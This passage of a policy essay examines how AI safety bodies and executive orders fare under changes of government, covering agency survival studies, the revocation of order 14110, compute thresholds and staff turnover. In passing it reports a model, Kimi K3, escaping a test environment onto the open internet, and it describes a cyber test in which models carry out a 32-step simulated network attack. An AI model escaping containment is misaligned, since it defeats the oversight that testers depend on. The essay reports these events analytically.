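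All of this is just as consistent with officials who saw new evidence and changed their minds. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same evidence would alarm both a conscientious official and one afraid of blame. The scope of the benchmarks is a slightly better clue. They measure only hacking, the danger then in the news. Officials guarding against blame would start with hacking because it was the danger most likely to make headlines, but a government with limited staff and an intelligence agency that already understood hacking would start there too. The voluntary terms have another obvious explanation, since AI companies had good reason to prefer them.

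The wish to claim credit may also have played a part. The White House had planned a signing with AI executives, and it publicised the final order. A president who wanted only to avoid blame would have sought less publicity.

Even clear evidence that officials wanted to protect themselves would not show that they chose badly. According to a *Book Review* of *The Blame Game*, Hood argues that the same act can deflect future blame and make an organisation more effective. Moving hacking tests to the National Security Agency might do both.

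### What would reveal the motive

Hinterleitner and Sager explain why precautions against blame are so hard to prove. When they work, no scandal follows, so nobody investigates. An official who benefits from unclear lines of responsibility may have inherited them, so showing that an arrangement protects an official is not enough to show that the official created it for that purpose.

They suggest working backwards from the arrangement to the decisions that produced it. For the American halt, that would mean finding out who proposed it, whether anyone offered to keep publishing the harmless reports, and what reason officials gave for refusing. Early drafts of the June order could show whether the voluntary terms came from the companies, the lawyers or the president's political staff. The documents the administration has declined to produce might answer some of these questions, although people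 worried about blame are often careful about what they write down.

Hinterleitner and Sager also suggest comparing areas that differ in how much blame they attract. Among AI bodies, the closest available comparison is Britain's institute, which tests many of the same companies' models and still publishes research. If it withholds only the details that would help an attacker, the danger of publishing cannot by itself explain why its American counterpart stopped publishing altogether.

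## Which bodies and orders survive a change of government?

The documents that might show why officials dropped a plan often stay secret, but whether an agency or order still exists is usually easy to find out. Political scientists have used official directories to track hundreds of agencies and thousands of presidential orders and look for what those that ended had in common. In the United States, agencies were more likely to end when the other party held the White House. In Britain, how far a government's politics differed from its predecessor's had no detectable effect on whether agencies ended. Neither study includes an AI body, and the two define the end of an agency differently.

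### How researchers measure survival

The simplest measure is the share of agencies that have closed, but some agencies have had more time to close than others. By the end of 1997, an agency that opened in 1950 could have closed at any point in 47 years, while one that opened in 1996 had existed for only about one year. Researchers also have to stop collecting data at some point, when they don't yet know how long the remaining agencies will last.

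Survival analysis deals with both problems by looking at one year at a time. If 200 agencies exist at the start of a year and 10 end during it, the hazard rate for that year is 5 percent. Researchers count each agency every year until the agency or the study ends, so they don't have to guess how long the survivors will last.

A *hazard ratio* compares the hazard rates of two groups. A ratio of 2 means that members of one group are twice as likely to end in a given year as members of the other, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are half as likely. The two agency studies below use a Cox model, which estimates these ratios while holding other measured factors constant. The model does not require an assumption about whether agencies become more or less likely to end as they age.

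The way agencies are counted can make them seem to last longer than they do. Herbert Kaufman examined 421 federal agencies in 1976 and found that only 27 had ended. But Lewis points out that Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appeared in neither list. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments, which may last longer than others.

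### American agencies, 1946 to 1997

Lewis followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that more than half of them, 251, had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, although 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.

An agency's risk of closure at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had less power to block its closure. A new majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect by itself, but it raised the risk further when the presidency also changed hands. If one party created an agency while in full control and the other party later took full control, the agency was about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

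Lewis got similar results when he replaced party labels with scores for how liberal or conservative each president and Congress was. He also found weaker evidence that any new administration raised an agency's risk of termination, even without a change of party. Lewis attributes this to presidents reorganising agencies to get control of them, though it would also fit new leaders wanting credit for their own plans.

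Legal origin mattered about as much as party. At any given time, agencies with their own statute had about half the risk of being closed as those the executive branch set up on its own authority. Lewis attributes this to the fact that closing a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and that such agencies find it easier to win allies on the committees that write their laws and budgets.

Some agencies ended for reasons other than opposition to them. The risk of an agency being ended was about two and a half times higher in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to mobilise. Agencies designed to be temporary also ended much sooner than others.

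### A worked example

How much these ratios affect an agency's prospects depends on how likely it already was to end. Suppose a body created by executive action has a 5 percent chance of ending in any year under a friendly president. That figure is invented, but it is not far from the average in Lewis's data, where 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years come to 3.8 percent a year.

An unfriendly president raises the yearly hazard from 5 percent to 5 × 1.67, or about 8.4 percent. The body's chance of surviving eight years at that hazard is (1 − 0.084)⁸, or about 50 percent. With a statute, the yearly hazard falls to 8.4 × 0.48, or about 4 percent, and the eight-year chance of survival rises to 0.96⁸, or about 72 percent.

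| Origin of the body | Eight years under a friendly president | Eight years under an unfriendly president |
|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 5.0 percent yearly hazard, 66 percent survive | 8.4 percent yearly hazard, 50 percent survive |
| Statute | 2.4 percent yearly hazard, 82 percent survive | 4.0 percent yearly hazard, 72 percent survive |

With these numbers, a statutory body under an unfriendly president is slightly more likely to survive than a body without a statute under a friendly one. Changing the baseline changes the survival figures but not this ranking. If the baseline were 2 percent, 76 percent of bodies without a statute and 88 percent of those with one would survive eight years under an unfriendly president. If it were 10 percent, the figures would be 23 and 51 percent.

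The ratios describe what happened to different kinds of agency but do not prove that a statute protects a body. Congress may pass statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and that support may be what keeps them open. Lewis's model accounts for war, unemployment and several other conditions, but not for each agency's initial support. If support explains most of the difference, a statute that barely passed would protect a body much less than the example suggests.

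The party effect is easier to interpret, because an agency does not choose which party wins the next election. But a new president's arrival may coincide with many other changes, such as a shift in public opinion about what the government should do.

### British bodies, 1985 to 2008

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty expected a change of government to be even more dangerous for agencies in Britain than in the United States. An American president needs the agreement of Congress to close a statutory agency, while a British government with a majority can normally get its laws through Parliament.

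Greasley and Hanretty studied 723 arm's-length bodies, which did public work without day-to-day direction from a minister. The bodies ranged from major regulators to the Apple and Pear Research Council, and 420 of them ended during the period studied. The researchers used a computer analysis of budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, then measured how far the current government stood from the one that had founded each body.

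That distance had no detectable effect. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference in the data) multiplied the hazard by 1.001, with a margin of error from roughly 0.89 to 1.12. A small effect could still exist, but the estimate makes the large effect they expected unlikely.

A body's purpose mattered more. Regulators had about half the hazard of bodies set up to represent groups such as consumers. Greasley and Hanretty attribute this to the credibility a government loses when it abolishes a regulator, because investors may then doubt that it will keep to the rules. Bodies that provided expert advice, or that kept politicians out of sensitive decisions, had a hazard about a quarter lower than representative bodies, though the evidence was weaker. Classifying the bodies required judgement, and the two researchers agreed on 76 percent of them when they first classified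 them separately.

AI testing institutes are more like the expert bodies than the regulators. They evaluate models, but the British and American institutes cannot order a company to change or withdraw one. Greasley and Hanretty's strongest finding about survival therefore does not apply to them unless a government gives them regulatory powers.

### Why might the two countries differ?

Greasley and Hanretty suggest three explanations for the lack of a party effect. British governments may not design agencies to serve their own political goals as American ones do, which would leave their successors less to undo. The two main parties may also avoid closing each other's agencies because each expects to lose power eventually and wants its own to survive. Or agencies may adapt to a new government just enough that it would gain nothing by closing them.

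The history of the Food Standards Agency suggests a further reason for restraint. Labour set up the agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new Conservative–Liberal Democrat government was considering abolishing it. The government kept the agency but gave ministers' departments its work on labelling and on checking that food was what sellers said it was. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. Greasley and Hanretty attribute the agency's survival to the need to maintain credibility, which they think protects regulators in general.

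Another problem is that the study period, 1985 to 2008, includes only one change of party, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. The data therefore show how a Labour government treated bodies created under the Conservatives, but not the reverse. Budget speeches moved left and right within each party's time in office, which gave Greasley and Hanretty more variation, but a speech about tax and spending may reveal little about what a minister thinks of a particular agency.

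They also excluded executive agencies, and James and colleagues found that ministers tended to end the executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Both British results could therefore be right. Governments may spare bodies that need independence to be credible but freely reorganise those that deliver services. Ministers may also care more about who founded an agency than about that person's party.

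### Executive orders

Most executive orders stay on the books indefinitely, even though they are easier to revoke than agencies are to abolish.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She argued that an order's lifespan depends on how it came about and on the political climate it later faces. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that builds on this work, reports that orders lasted longer if presidents issued them while the other party controlled Congress, based them on a recent statute or used them for foreign policy. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower argues that orders that emerge from conflict between the branches last longer because they are of higher quality and have wider agreement.

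Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected and extended Thrower's data. They counted about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders between 1937 and early 2021, so presidents never revoked about 75 percent of them. They also found that the original data listed the wrong revoking president for 65 orders, mostly because the presidency changed hands partway through a year.

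Lowande and Poznansky found that correcting the errors left Thrower's results broadly the same, but changing the control variables did not. Depending on which controls they included, the effect of almost every political factor could be positive, negative or too uncertain to tell. The most stable finding was about disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one now in office. This gives some support to the idea that political opponents threaten an order, but little support to claims about divided government.

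A single order also accounts for about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. The clean-up got press coverage and suited his campaign against red tape, but it changed very little policy. If each revocation is treated as a reversal, it looks like one of the most dramatic changes of course in modern American history.

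Revoking an order does not always undo its effects. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered local police to return some military equipment, such as tracked armoured vehicles, that the federal government had given them. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the government had scrapped much of the equipment. Lowande and Poznansky call such results "immutable" and estimate that about 41 percent of orders aim for them, for example by selling property or setting aside land. Presidents later revoked 30 percent of other orders but 21 percent of these, perhaps because there was less to gain from revoking them.

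This distinction helps explain why the reporting duty in Biden's AI order ended with the order, since it needed continued enforcement, while NIST's finished guidance outlasted it. A president who expects a hostile successor can therefore preserve more by finishing work early than by writing rules that need continued enforcement, although some dangers require that enforcement.

### Does a change of party lead to more reversals?

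Simple counts show a smaller party effect than Thrower's model suggests. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), by James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, found that later presidents had reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman to Obama, or 12 percent. The average number of reversals per year was nearly the same whether or not the White House had changed parties.

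A likely reason, offered by Pfiffner and Lee, is that most orders are routine. If the parties fight over only a small fraction of orders, an average across all orders will hide most of the conflict. Orders on government secrecy, for example, went back and forth between Carter, Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama.

The 12 percent figure also cannot include the 1986 clean-up, because Pfiffner and Lee count no more than 64 reversals for any president. This partly explains why their total is so much lower than Lowande and Poznansky's, which also covers more years.

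Presidents seem to revoke mostly recent orders. A 2017 article, summarised on the website of California State University, San Bernardino, found that about 80 percent of the orders Obama revoked were by his immediate predecessor, George W. Bush. The share was the same for George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan, a fellow Republican he had served as vice president. Party conflict cannot explain the elder Bush's pattern. A wish for personal credit might, but so might the fact that recent orders are more likely to deal with current problems.

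By these standards, Trump's 2025 revocations were exceptionally fast. In Pfiffner and Lee's data, which end before Trump's first term, no president reversed more than eight earlier orders in his first 30 days. Trump revoked dozens on his first day back in office, including Biden's AI order. Biden had issued that order while Republicans controlled the House, a condition Thrower associates with longer-lasting orders. But the parties showed little sign of the agreement that she thinks makes such orders last. The order was also long and widely reported, and *Between Two Fires* found that presidents were more likely to change orders that were complex or attracted attention.

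### How far do these results apply to AI bodies?

AI institutes differ from the agencies in these studies in at least three ways: they are small, new and unusually prominent.

Lewis found no clear evidence that small agencies are easier to close, though people often assume they are because fewer employees and customers will object. He measured size by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, and he left out research bodies and any office too small to appear in the government's official manual. The US testing centre, a small unit inside NIST, would probably have been too small to include. Britain's institute has much more money, but it would not count as an arm's-length body in Greasley and Hanretty's data because it is part of a ministry.

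AI bodies are so new that their record so far is of limited use. The British bodies that ended had lasted a median of ten years, while the first AI safety institutes are only three years old. An institute with a 10 percent chance of closing each year would still have a 73 percent chance of surviving its first three. The survival of the British and American institutes so far is therefore weak evidence that they are safe from closure.

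The American centre has already been through the kind of political change that Lewis found dangerous for agencies. When it opened in November 2023, a Democrat was president and Republicans controlled the House. From January 2025, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Lewis estimates that such a change makes an agency roughly three times as likely to close in a given year. If the centre's yearly chance of closing had been 5 percent, it would rise to about 15 percent, which still leaves a 52 percent chance of surviving a four-year term. The centre's survival is therefore consistent with his findings, though even its closure would have been only weak evidence for them.

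Prominence is the hardest difference to allow for. Most of the agencies in these studies drew little public interest, whereas heads of government now talk about AI testing in speeches. Voters might notice if a leader closed a prominent institute, but a leader also has more to gain from taking control of one. We cannot tell from these studies which effect is larger.

The centre has also lacked a statute of its own. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed it, the centre would join the statutory agencies, which had about half the hazard in Lewis's data. Its own risk might not fall by half, because a Congress willing to pass the bill would probably have protected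 the centre to some extent anyway.

### When does a renamed body count as dead?

A researcher who wanted to add the American centre to one of these datasets would first have to decide whether it has ended. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it closes along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, but not if only its name changes. He applied a similar rule to new agencies. For example, he did not treat the Social Security Administration as new when it gained independence and some new duties in 1994, because it kept its name.

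Greasley and Hanretty use a much broader definition, which counts mergers, splits and replacements. They argue that renaming a body can also erase its reputation. They are interested in whether investors and other outsiders still know what to expect, so by their definition a body can end while its staff carry on with the same work.

| Event | Under Lewis's rule | Under Greasley and Hanretty's rule |
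|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025 | Survives, because it stayed in NIST and kept most of its functions | Probably ends, because the new name came with a public break from the old approach |
| CAISI becomes CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Survives, because only the name changed | Unclear, because the new term applied across the whole government |
| Senior officials move to the White House, if this goes ahead | Could end, if the centre itself moves and its functions change | Could end, if outsiders come to see it as a different body |

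The third case is the most difficult. Reuters reported in October 2026 that three senior officials would move, but that doesn't amount to moving the agency. In November ABC News still described the centre as a division of the Commerce Department. The centre had stopped publishing its research, which is arguably a change of function, but it still had the job of evaluating models. It therefore had no endings in its first three years under the most natural reading of Lewis's rule, and possibly one or two under the broader rule.

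The choice of rule could also affect the comparison between the two countries. If many of the endings in the British data were administrative mergers or renamings unrelated to party, they would make a real party effect harder to detect. Greasley and Hanretty did not analyse each kind of ending separately, so their results don't show whether this happened. But they did find more closures under right-wing governments, so their broad definition did not hide every effect of politics.

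For the American centre, the rule affects whether party looks like the cause. If the AI Safety Institute ended in June 2025, it ended under a president from the other party, as Lewis's results would lead us to expect. But CAISI would then count as a new body, founded by Trump's own administration. If it too ended when it became CAISSI, it lasted little more than a year and ended with no change of president.

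## When is dropping the earlier plan the right decision?

Governments sometimes adopt bad plans, and somebody has to be able to end them. The number of plans dropped therefore doesn't show how many were dropped by mistake. New leaders are often well placed to end a bad plan because they won an election more recently, have seen newer evidence and haven't staked their reputation on it.

### The right to change course

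Thomas Jefferson put an extreme version of the democratic argument to James Madison in September 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living, calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time. Otherwise people would live under rules made by a majority they could no longer vote out. Madison replied that one generation often does things for the benefit of the next and can fairly ask it to carry some of the cost. He also thought that nobody could rely on laws that kept expiring.

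Jefferson's side of the argument is the easier one to defend when the earlier plan is an executive order. Biden issued order 14110 on his own authority as the elected president, and Trump won the next election. If Biden's order could bind Trump, the losing side's programme would outrank the winner's. The Republicans had also promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, so voters had notice. Few of them probably chose a president on that basis, but winning the election still gave Trump the authority to decide.

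The argument is weaker for anything Congress has written into law, because voters elected Congress too. If each new president could redirect any agency regardless of its statute, Congress would have little reason to pass such statutes. Having the right to drop a plan also doesn't oblige a president to drop it. Richard Nixon lost the 1960 election to John Kennedy, but as president he kept Kennedy's moon programme going until it succeeded.

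### Plans that go out of date

AI changes faster than most plans for it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that rules for fast-changing technology often become outdated before anyone can implement them. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects any fixed legal threshold to go wrong by default. It may catch large systems that turn out harmless, miss smaller ones that turn out dangerous, or do both.

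Changes in AI are a good reason to revise plans often, but this applies to a founder as much as to a successor, and a plan can be revised without being removed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. The European Commission can revise the computing threshold in the AI Act without full parliamentary approval, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out. Order 14110 similarly set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Secretary could replace. A leader who wants to abolish a plan because AI has moved on therefore has to explain why an update would not be enough.

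### Why newcomers find it easier to stop

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, began the research on *escalation of commitment* with an experiment in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. Students who learned that somebody else had made that choice gave it about $9 million. People responsible for a failing project seem to put more into it because they want to have been right.

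*Escalation at the credit window*, a later study by Staw and two co-authors, looked for the effect in 132 California banks over nine years. It found that turnover among senior executives predicted both larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans. Loan losses did not predict turnover, so the banks were probably not just firing people whose loans had already failed. By the same reasoning, a minister who launched a testing programme and defended it in parliament is badly placed to notice when its tests no longer measure anything useful.

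Quicker write-offs are not always better, though. A new executive has a reason to write off doubtful loans early, while people will still blame the previous executive for the losses. Staw's students also knew that the division was failing, whereas a new president often does not know whether an inherited plan is failing.

An invented example shows how much that knowledge matters. Suppose that 30 out of 100 plans are failing and 70 are sound. The founders, reluctant to admit mistakes, would end only 6 of the failing plans and none of the sound ones, so they would make 24 wrong decisions. Newcomers would end 24 of the failing plans, but they would also end 21 sound ones because they can't easily tell the two kinds apart. Including the 6 failing plans they keep, they would make 27 wrong decisions. If they studied the plans first and still ended 24 failing ones but only 7 sound ones, they would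 make 13. British ministers do not seem to have studied agencies this way before closing them, since they closed good ones about as readily as bad ones.

In 1929, G. K. Chesterton gave the classic argument for understanding something before removing it. A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would refuse until the reformer could explain why somebody had put it there. The purpose of a safety plan is unusually easy to miss, because the danger it addresses may not have arrived, and the officials who could explain it may have left with the last government. Order 14110's reporting rule covered no known model when Biden signed it, which looks pointless to anyone who doesn't realise that its drafters were writing for the next generation of models.

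### Four questions

Newcomers should have the power to drop a plan, then, but outsiders can still judge how they use it. Four questions help.

1. Did the leader give new evidence or a stated difference of values? Either will do. But a claim that the old plan does harm is a claim about facts, and winning an election does not make it true.
2. Did anyone evaluate the old plan? A quick review counts if it looked at what the plan had achieved.
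3. Does something now perform each safety function that mattered? A leader may decide that a function never mattered, but should say so.
4. Did the government keep the data and records? Keeping them costs little, and a later government needs them if the decision turns out to be wrong.

A leader can fail some of these questions and still turn out to be right by luck, since the questions measure only how carefully the leader decided.

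### The revocation of order 14110

Trump did openly disagree with Biden about values. Biden had asked agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, while Trump's order 14179, published in the Federal Register, called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that experts had expected Trump to care less about discrimination and more about the workforce and cybersecurity.

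He also called existing policies "barriers to American AI innovation", but offered no evidence for this factual claim. Reports to the Commerce Department on a handful of very large models seem unlikely to have held the industry back much. His stated values also don't explain why the government should stop hearing about tests for biological weapons risks. So he gave an adequate reason for dropping parts of the order, but not for dropping the reporting duty.

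The review came too late to inform the decision to revoke Biden's order. It also assessed whether each action fitted the new policy, not whether it had worked. The order was so new, though, that there were few results to measure. An evaluation might also have led to a stricter order, since Government Technology noted that some experts thought Biden's did not go far enough.

Whether anything has replaced the order's safety functions depends on the function. One that people often overlook was the reporting of large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a threshold of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, so officials would have learned from the reports who could train a very large model before anyone did.

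| Safety function under order 14110 | What performs it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling the government the results of companies' safety tests | Voluntary access to some models before release |
| Telling it about very large training runs | No duty in the June 2026 order |
| Telling it about very large computing clusters | No duty in the June 2026 order |
| Testing high-risk AI that agencies use themselves | The 2025 budget office memo |

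In one respect the voluntary arrangement is better than what it replaced, since the June 2026 order lets officials examine the model, while Biden's order gave them the results of companies' own tests. But Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Trump left open what happens to a company that stays out. He also signed the order more than sixteen months after revoking Biden's, and for most of that time the only federal substitute was the testing centre's agreements with two companies.

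States have filled part of the gap. The first obligations under California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish their safety frameworks. The federal FRONTIER Act, still only a proposal, would require independent audits and incident reports nationwide (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). No AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Some of the lost functions have come back, but late and mostly in voluntary form.

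Trump's Executive Order 14179 included no instruction about keeping data, though federal law generally bars agencies from destroying records when a policy ends. NIST's finished guidance stayed available. Biden's White House said in January 2024 that developers had begun sending in safety information, but it is unclear what the Commerce Department did with it after Trump revoked Biden's order.

Trump was entitled to revoke the order, and he had told voters he would. But he would have given up almost nothing by ordering the review first, keeping the reporting duty in force while the review ran, and revoking the rest of the order on his first day.

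### The 10²⁶ threshold

A leader could sensibly drop the reporting threshold in Biden's order and keep the duty to report, so the threshold should be judged separately. It applies to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable settings) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations.

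The 10²⁶ figure remained in use after the order ended. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists California and New York as using it, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Supporters like a compute threshold because a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. They also like that the threshold exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The law firm Cravath (2026) adds that developers need a clear line, because a test with several qualitative parts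 would leave them unsure whether the rules applied, but it still wants regulators to choose the measure carefully.

By late 2026 the case against the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had become much stronger. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He explained that much recent progress has come from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the compute total includes reinforcement learning.

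Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated attempts. None of the regimes it compares imposes a duty based on this kind of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no regime independently checks the figures developers report. Any sharp threshold may also tempt companies to stay just below it, a worry Brookings attributes to some observers of SB 53.

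Critics who agree that the 10²⁶-FLOPs threshold is wrong disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. David Sacks, who as Trump's AI adviser was one of the three officials told to review Biden's policies in 2025, objects that 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the leading models are at about 10²⁷. This is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure, unless other companies use far more computing or Anthropic's largest models are exceptions.

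Much of this dispute is about what the threshold is for. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Someone who wants to catch every model that could help an amateur make a pathogen should keep lowering the threshold, while someone who wants to cover only the few leading companies should raise it whenever those companies' training runs grow.

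Other measures have problems too. A Michigan bill would use spending instead, covering developers that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But developers using cheaper methods would stay below that threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

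Trump had none of this evidence in January 2025, and he gave no reason for dropping the threshold in particular. Order 14179 does not mention it. Later evidence supports a lower threshold, or a second test based on ability, but does not support ending reports altogether. Nobody had evaluated the threshold, and the Commerce Department never got the chance to use its power to update it.

The National Security Agency's benchmarks are better than the 10²⁶-operation threshold at catching models with dangerous hacking abilities, because they can detect such a model however little computing it took to train. But they cover no other danger, and they work only on models that developers choose to submit.

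The loss of records may matter most. Laboratories keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a drawback. If the reporting duty had stayed in force, officials would have had nearly two years of confidential figures to compare with test results. The figures would have been incomplete, since most of this year's Claude models fell below the reporting threshold. But seeing capable models appear without reports would have given officials an early sign that the threshold was too high. Congress is instead debating where to set a new threshold using whatever figures the companies and their critics choose to release.

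## What does repeated replacement cost long-term safety work?

When Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025, the government lost its chance to build a record of how companies were training their models. A safety programme whose plan is replaced can also lose staff, tests, partners and the months it needs to start again. Some of these losses appear in the short history of AI bodies, but researchers have measured others only outside AI, such as in Brazilian schools. Harm can begin even before a repeal, because people who expect a rule to disappear have little reason to prepare for it.

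### A year's gap in a fast-moving field

The most obvious harm is a gap in which nobody does the work. After Biden's reporting duty ended, more than sixteen months passed before Trump asked developers for early access to their models. How much such a gap matters depends on how far AI advances during it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in 12 months (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings), so testers who stopped work when models could do one-hour tasks would return a year later to models that can do ten-hour tasks.

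METR's figures for a longer period suggest a somewhat slower pace. METR estimated the time horizon at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months, or a sevenfold increase in a year. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable. By contrast, if the danger that a safety body watches in a slower field doubled every five years, it would grow by only 15 percent during a year's gap, and most of the old tests would still be useful.

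A test stops being useful for comparing models once most new ones pass it. The British and American institutes describe a test that may be nearing that point in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test, called The Last Ones, requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July 2026, four publicly released models had completed it, the best in seven attempts out of ten. The next test will have to be longer, and longer tests take more work to design and to try out on human experts. A body that pauses for a year therefore has more tests to replace, and each replacement takes more work.

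Tests and expertise go out of date at this pace whether or not the danger grows as quickly. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the danger, because a model that can write software for ten hours is not necessarily any better at designing a pathogen.

A body can also stay open without a permanent head. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the American centre had no permanent director at a critical moment. He pointed out that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. But somebody else was running that test, and a permanent director probably would not have prevented the escape.

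### Experts who leave

Much of a testing body's knowledge is in the heads of its staff. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied whether American career officials leave when the presidency changes hands, even though they keep their posts. According to an NBER summary of the paper, *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections* (2017), the data cover 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four new presidents.

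After a new administration took over, turnover among senior career executives rose by 1.6 percentage points, or 20 percent, which implies a normal rate of about 8 percent a year. Among ordinary supervisors it rose by only 0.2 points. Executives one level below the senior ones became less likely to leave, perhaps because they hoped to get their bosses' vacated jobs. The effect on senior staff was larger where an agency's work clashed with the president's agenda, as at the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican. Bolton and colleagues estimate that political factors together raised senior turnover in some agencies by 30.9 percent during an administration's first three years.

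These effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. If senior officials left at a rate of 8 percent a year, 22 out of 100 would be gone after three years. If the rate were 20 percent higher throughout, 26 would be gone, and if it were 30.9 percent higher, 28 would be.

Bolton and colleagues explain the departures by supposing that officials care about influence and policy as well as pay. In their model, an official's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from what the official would have chosen. An official with half the say over a policy can halve that distance, and so dislikes the policy a quarter as much as one with no say. If a new president takes that say away, the dislike quadruples. If the new president's aims are also twice as far from the official's own as the last president's were, it grows sixteenfold.

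*Quitting in Protest*, a later model by Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), examines what happens to an agency when control keeps changing hands. A president who makes policy centrally can impose it on an agency, and officials who dislike it can quit to avoid taking part. Committed moderates tend to leave, while officials with extreme views often stay in the hope of shaping policy under a friendlier president. After several changes of party, the agency is left with extremists and people who put in little effort. The model assumes that every policy goes ahead in full whether or not the official stays, which makes quitting more attractive than it may be in practice. It is also only a theory of how agencies could lose committed staff, and doesn't show that this has happened at any AI body.

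By contrast, *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, found substantial turnover among political appointees but "virtually no political cycles in the civil service" in federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019. Bolton and colleagues also found that most of the workforce was stable, so the two studies disagree mainly about a fairly small group of senior people.

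None of this research is about AI. Turnover could do more damage at an AI testing body, because it is small enough for one specialist's departure to end a line of work, and because AI companies would pay many of its staff far more. CAISI's early losses were also less orderly than any turnover modelled in this research. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. If a past job at a leading AI laboratory can disqualify a candidate, the government has excluded many of the people who know most about AI models.

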